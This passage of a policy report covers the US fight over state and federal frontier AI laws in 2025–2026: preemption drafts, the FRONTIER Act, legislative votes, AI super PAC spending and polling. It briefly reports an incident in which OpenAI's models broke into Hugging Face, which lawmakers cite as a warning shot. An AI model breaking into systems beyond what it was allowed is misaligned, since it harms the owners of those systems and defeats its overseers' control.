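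| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Overrides state AI laws | Probably displaces both | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act (November) | States may be stricter than the federal rules | Leaves both in force | An updated version of the July bill |

The White House argued that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It would have let states keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and it advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. The effect on the frontier laws would have been close to that of the 2025 moratorium, since no comparable federal duties would have replaced them.

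In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a different exchange in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes the draft as an effort to "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Large developers would follow one set of rules. State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and help enforce those rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million.

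The bipartisan draft would have preempted more than state laws on catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have barred states from passing laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, but they could still have regulated how models are used. California would therefore have lost a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated images, audio and video.

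The three-year limit was meant to make Congress return to the subject. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the sections on frontier developers and independent verification would also expire after three years. If Congress failed to act by then, the states would regain their powers just as the federal rules expired.

### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. They had narrowed the preemption, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, and won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

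*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) stops states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers laws already in force. The sponsors clearly intend it to, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets.

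The narrower wording still leaves states some room to regulate. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. California's proposed cap on computing power for self-improving AI might also survive, though its accompanying monthly safety reports probably would not. A court could still strike down the cap if it found that the cap interfered with the federal system. The June draft would have blocked the cap more clearly, because the cap is a law on model development.

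In return, the bill would set stronger rules than either state has. Its main duties apply to a developer that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counted over three years. This would cover a company with large investments and little revenue, which SB 53's revenue test misses. Covered developers would need a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

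For each model, the verifier would assess whether the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. Neither state's law sets this test. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop training, releasing or internally using the model. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

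The sponsors' summary also describes a broader reporting duty than SB 53's. It lists loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights as reportable incidents, without mentioning SB 53's condition that they result in death or injury.

The objection is that the bill would depend on a federal administration willing to use it. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. State attorneys general could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, but the US attorney general could put a state's case on hold by filing a federal one over the same violations. States could not write stricter rules of their own even if the federal government enforced the law weakly, and this restriction, unlike the one in the June draft, would not expire. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected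 to the preemption and noted that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The Hugging Face incident added urgency but did not produce a law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models during tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have overridden state laws.

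On September 16 Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues urged House leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur". In their letter, summarized in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they noted that House committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. A week earlier, however, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced.

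Trahan then released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text still to come, Targeted News Service reported. The revision would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stay in force, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and California could go ahead with the stricter rules its legislators proposed in December.

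Making the federal rules a floor removes the main objection to the July bill, but it also gives up much of what the bill offered the industry. In July Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard". Under the new version, they would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state ones, so companies that supported the July bill for its uniformity have less reason to support this one.

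None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

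## Is this a fight between Democrats and Republicans?

Democrats wrote and signed all three state laws on frontier models. But most Republicans in the Illinois legislature and the New York Senate voted for their state's law, and one of the first state bills the White House tried to stop came from a Republican in Utah.

The dispute combines three disagreements that people often treat as one: between Democrats and Republicans, between the states and the federal government, and between much of the AI industry and its critics. For example, a member of Congress can want strict rules for AI companies but think the federal government should write them, and a governor can defend states' right to regulate AI without caring much about catastrophic risk.

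### How the legislatures voted

The table shows the votes that sent each bill to the governor. For New York and Illinois, the last column gives the fewest Republicans who could have voted yes, given how many seats Democrats held.

| State | Lower house | Senate | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, September 2025) | 59–7 | 29–8 | 4 in the Assembly, probably very few in the Senate |
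| New York (RAISE Act, June 2025) | 119–22 | 58–1 | At least 16 in the Assembly and 17 in the Senate |
| Illinois (SB 315, May 2026) | 110–0 | 52–5 | At least 32 in the House and 12 in the Senate |

Many New York Republicans voted for the original RAISE Act, which was stricter than the version Hochul, a Democrat, was willing to sign.

The Illinois totals come from Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois SB 315 Heads to Governor*. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) also describes the support as nearly unanimous, and takes it as a sign that members of Trump's party will work with Democrats while Congress does nothing. That may read too much into the vote. Republicans are a small minority in the Illinois legislature and could not have stopped the bill, so they had little to lose by voting for it.

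In California, the parties diverged on SB 53 as the bill expanded. All ten Republican senators voted for it in May 2025, before it contained its main duties, according to the roll call in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). In September, with those duties included, the Senate voted 29–8 for the bill, close to the 30–10 result that a strict party-line vote would have produced.

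FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four Republicans among the 59 Assembly members who voted for SB 53: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. The other 16 Republicans voted no or did not vote. In California, not voting has much the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs a majority of all members to pass. Dixon was vice chair of the privacy committee, which had studied the bill in detail. When that committee approved the final text on September 11, she was the only one of its four Republicans to vote yes.

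### What makes it look partisan

The strongest evidence for a party divide is the public statements by each side's leaders. In November 2025 Trump accused some states of trying to build "DEI ideology" into AI models, a charge aimed at laws on discrimination such as Colorado's. After he signed his executive order that December, Newsom said Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, were "running a con". Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later and criticized the federal government for failing to protect the public.

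JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, went further when he signed SB 315. He said Congress and the president had not passed a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois. Wiener had made SB 53 a response to Trump from the beginning. In a statement included in a California Senate committee's analysis of the bill, he accused the new administration of "shredding the guardrails" on advanced AI.

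Some of this is campaigning, because Newsom and Pritzker are both widely seen as possible 2028 presidential candidates and either benefits from a state law that Trump dislikes. Their rhetoric is also a poor guide to how hard they pushed for regulation, since Newsom vetoed a much stronger bill when Biden was president.

### Republicans who defend state laws

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, the most common evidence that the issue isn't partisan, exaggerates Republican opposition to the moratorium. The Markup (2025) attributes the moratorium's defeat to united Democrats and "a handful of Republicans", which was enough because the Republican majority was slim. Once the measure was certain to fail, every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to remove it, including Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate version.

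Still, Republican dissent reached well beyond the Senate. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. When House leaders revived the idea that November, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called it a "subsidy to Big Tech". The Republicans who opposed preemption mostly wanted to protect children, workers and the authority of their states, and worried about fake videos of real people. Their opposition protected SB 53, but few mentioned catastrophic risk, so it didn't amount to support for the law.

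Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, is the clearest case of a Republican who wanted a frontier AI law. He introduced a bill that would have made developers of frontier models publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. The White House pressed him to drop it, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and it did not become law. Fiefia then ran for the state Senate, attacked the AI industry's political spending and won his race in June 2026. He plans to keep working on AI legislation in the Senate.

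The White House was more tolerant of other AI laws. It said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. The Associated Press lists both Republican states (Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) and Democratic states (Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon) among those that restricted chatbots in 2026. The administration cared more about what a law regulated than who had sponsored it. It opposed a Republican's bill on frontier models but accepted chatbot laws from states of both parties.

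Pressure from a Republican president may help explain why only Democratic states have frontier laws. He can put far more pressure on Republican legislators, who may need his endorsement, than on Democrats, who can gain by defying him. One bill in Utah isn't enough to prove that this kept other Republican states from acting, but it means the list of states with laws probably understates Republican interest in passing them.

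### Democrats who oppose state laws

Some of the most effective opponents of state regulation have been Democrats. In August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California took the unusual step of writing to Newsom to oppose SB 1047. They called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Mission Local asked them about the letter after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most declined to comment or did not respond, but Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their position.

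Khanna's reason was that he thinks regulation works better at the federal level. He wants an AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blames for the incident. That would be stricter than anything in SB 53, which leaves training methods to the companies.

The dispute over the House draft that would have replaced the state frontier laws for three years did not follow party lines. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on the draft with a Republican, and *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as an answer to the White House's call for a federal standard. Leading members of both parties criticized it, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Marsha Blackburn,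 the Republican senator who had helped defeat the moratorium, was promoting a rival federal bill with strict safeguards for children.

### Alex Bores's race for Congress

The industry's most expensive fight of 2026 was over a Democratic primary. In October 2025 Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, the retiring Manhattan congressman. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary would almost certainly win the seat. Bores is a computer engineer who worked for the data company Palantir and says he left over its work on immigration enforcement.

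Leading the Future, a super PAC, soon made him its main target. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the PAC's main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes Brockman and several other backers as major Trump donors.

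The group says it favors regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. One of its early advertisements warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". But one new member of the House would have little effect on federal AI law, so the group's larger purpose was probably to warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, an industry association that opposed SB 53, gave this explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He thought the group wanted politicians to know it would go after anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input, while its opponents wanted to show they would support such a politician.

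Those opponents also had money from the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes blocking state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Super PACs linked to the nonprofit backed Bores, as did Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, who pledged another $3.5 million. Leading the Future accused Anthropic and its allies of trying to "buy regulatory control of AI for themselves", according to The Verge Today.

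Groups supporting Bores spent a total of $19.26 million, and Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. He lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, by 39.1% to 35%.

Lasher's victory was a mixed result for Leading the Future, because he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies involved that he would not take his cues from either of them. The group did not publicly celebrate the result, which kept an author of the act out of Congress but would send one of its co-sponsors there.

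Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made Bores better known, but his allies also outspent his opponents by more than two to one, and nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from that of $19 million in support.

Lasher had other advantages. He was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with $10 million. Hochul, who had rewritten Bores's bill before signing it, attended Lasher's election-night party.

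The result shows that a candidate can survive heavy spending by the AI industry, at least when comparable money backs the candidate. It cannot show how Republicans or independents feel about frontier laws, because only registered Democrats could vote. Voters also weren't choosing for or against the RAISE Act, since the two leading candidates agreed on it.

### Where the AI money went

By late June, AI super PACs had spent about $50 million on the 2026 elections, Rogelberg reports. Nearly $28 million came from groups favoring stronger safety rules and $22 million from groups favoring lighter regulation. Outside the Bores race in New York, however, the groups favoring lighter regulation had spent more, about $14 million compared with about $9 million from the safety groups.

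Both networks work with both parties because each wants allies in whichever party holds power. Leading the Future has one super PAC for Democratic races, Think Big, and another for Republican ones, American Mission. Public First divides its spending the same way, with Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races and Defending Our Values for Republican ones.

In Florida the fight was among Republicans. DeSantis proposed his own state protections against AI in December 2025, and Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Republican congressman Byron Donalds in the race to succeed DeSantis. Meta funded super PACs focused on AI policy in Texas and California.

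Scott Wiener's campaign also shows that the AI industry is politically divided. In the fall campaign for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat, he faced Connie Chan, a city supervisor and fellow Democrat. Mission Local reports that employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI gave him hundreds of thousands of dollars in support, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and its president was paying for the campaign against Bores. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

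Unlike Senator Bernie Sanders, Wiener does not want to stop AI development altogether. He argues that it is too late because anyone can already download and modify many capable models, a large number of them developed abroad.

In early September he joined Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois representative who wrote that state's frontier law, in a public appeal to the leading AI companies. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the three asked for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, in which the companies would negotiate a common pace of development and let third parties verify it. They called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. All three are Democrats who had just passed AI laws, but they turned to the companies for the next step because they did not expect any legislature,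 including their own, to move quickly enough.

### What voters think

Voters are less divided by party than their leaders are. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said it should. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

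The parties differ more on whom they trust. In another Pew survey that year, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That gap may partly reflect opinions of Trump, who was president at the time.

These surveys were done before SB 53 became law, and none asked people to choose between state and federal rules. They show broad support for regulation in principle, which is easier to give than support for a particular law with particular drawbacks. Concern remained high in March 2026, when an NBC News poll found that 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

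Few people vote based on AI policy. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 2026 about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th. That leaves politicians of both parties fairly free to follow donors, party leaders or their own judgment, and gives super PACs little reason to campaign on AI itself.

### What the midterms changed

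Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over on January 3, 2027. The most immediate effect is that any federal law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act will need Democratic support. Republicans tried to pass the 2025 moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can approve such bills by a simple majority, but they will no longer be able to do that without control of Congress.

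Democrats cannot pass their own version alone either. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The states benefit from a deadlock because their laws stay in force until Congress agrees on something else.

The election also strengthened Democrats who want federal rules that states may exceed. Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act in this direction about two weeks after the vote, which suggests she expected a better bargaining position in the new Congress. Democrats still have to agree on how much freedom to leave the states. Khanna and Trahan had both argued for a national standard before the election, and Democratic governors now have their own laws to defend.
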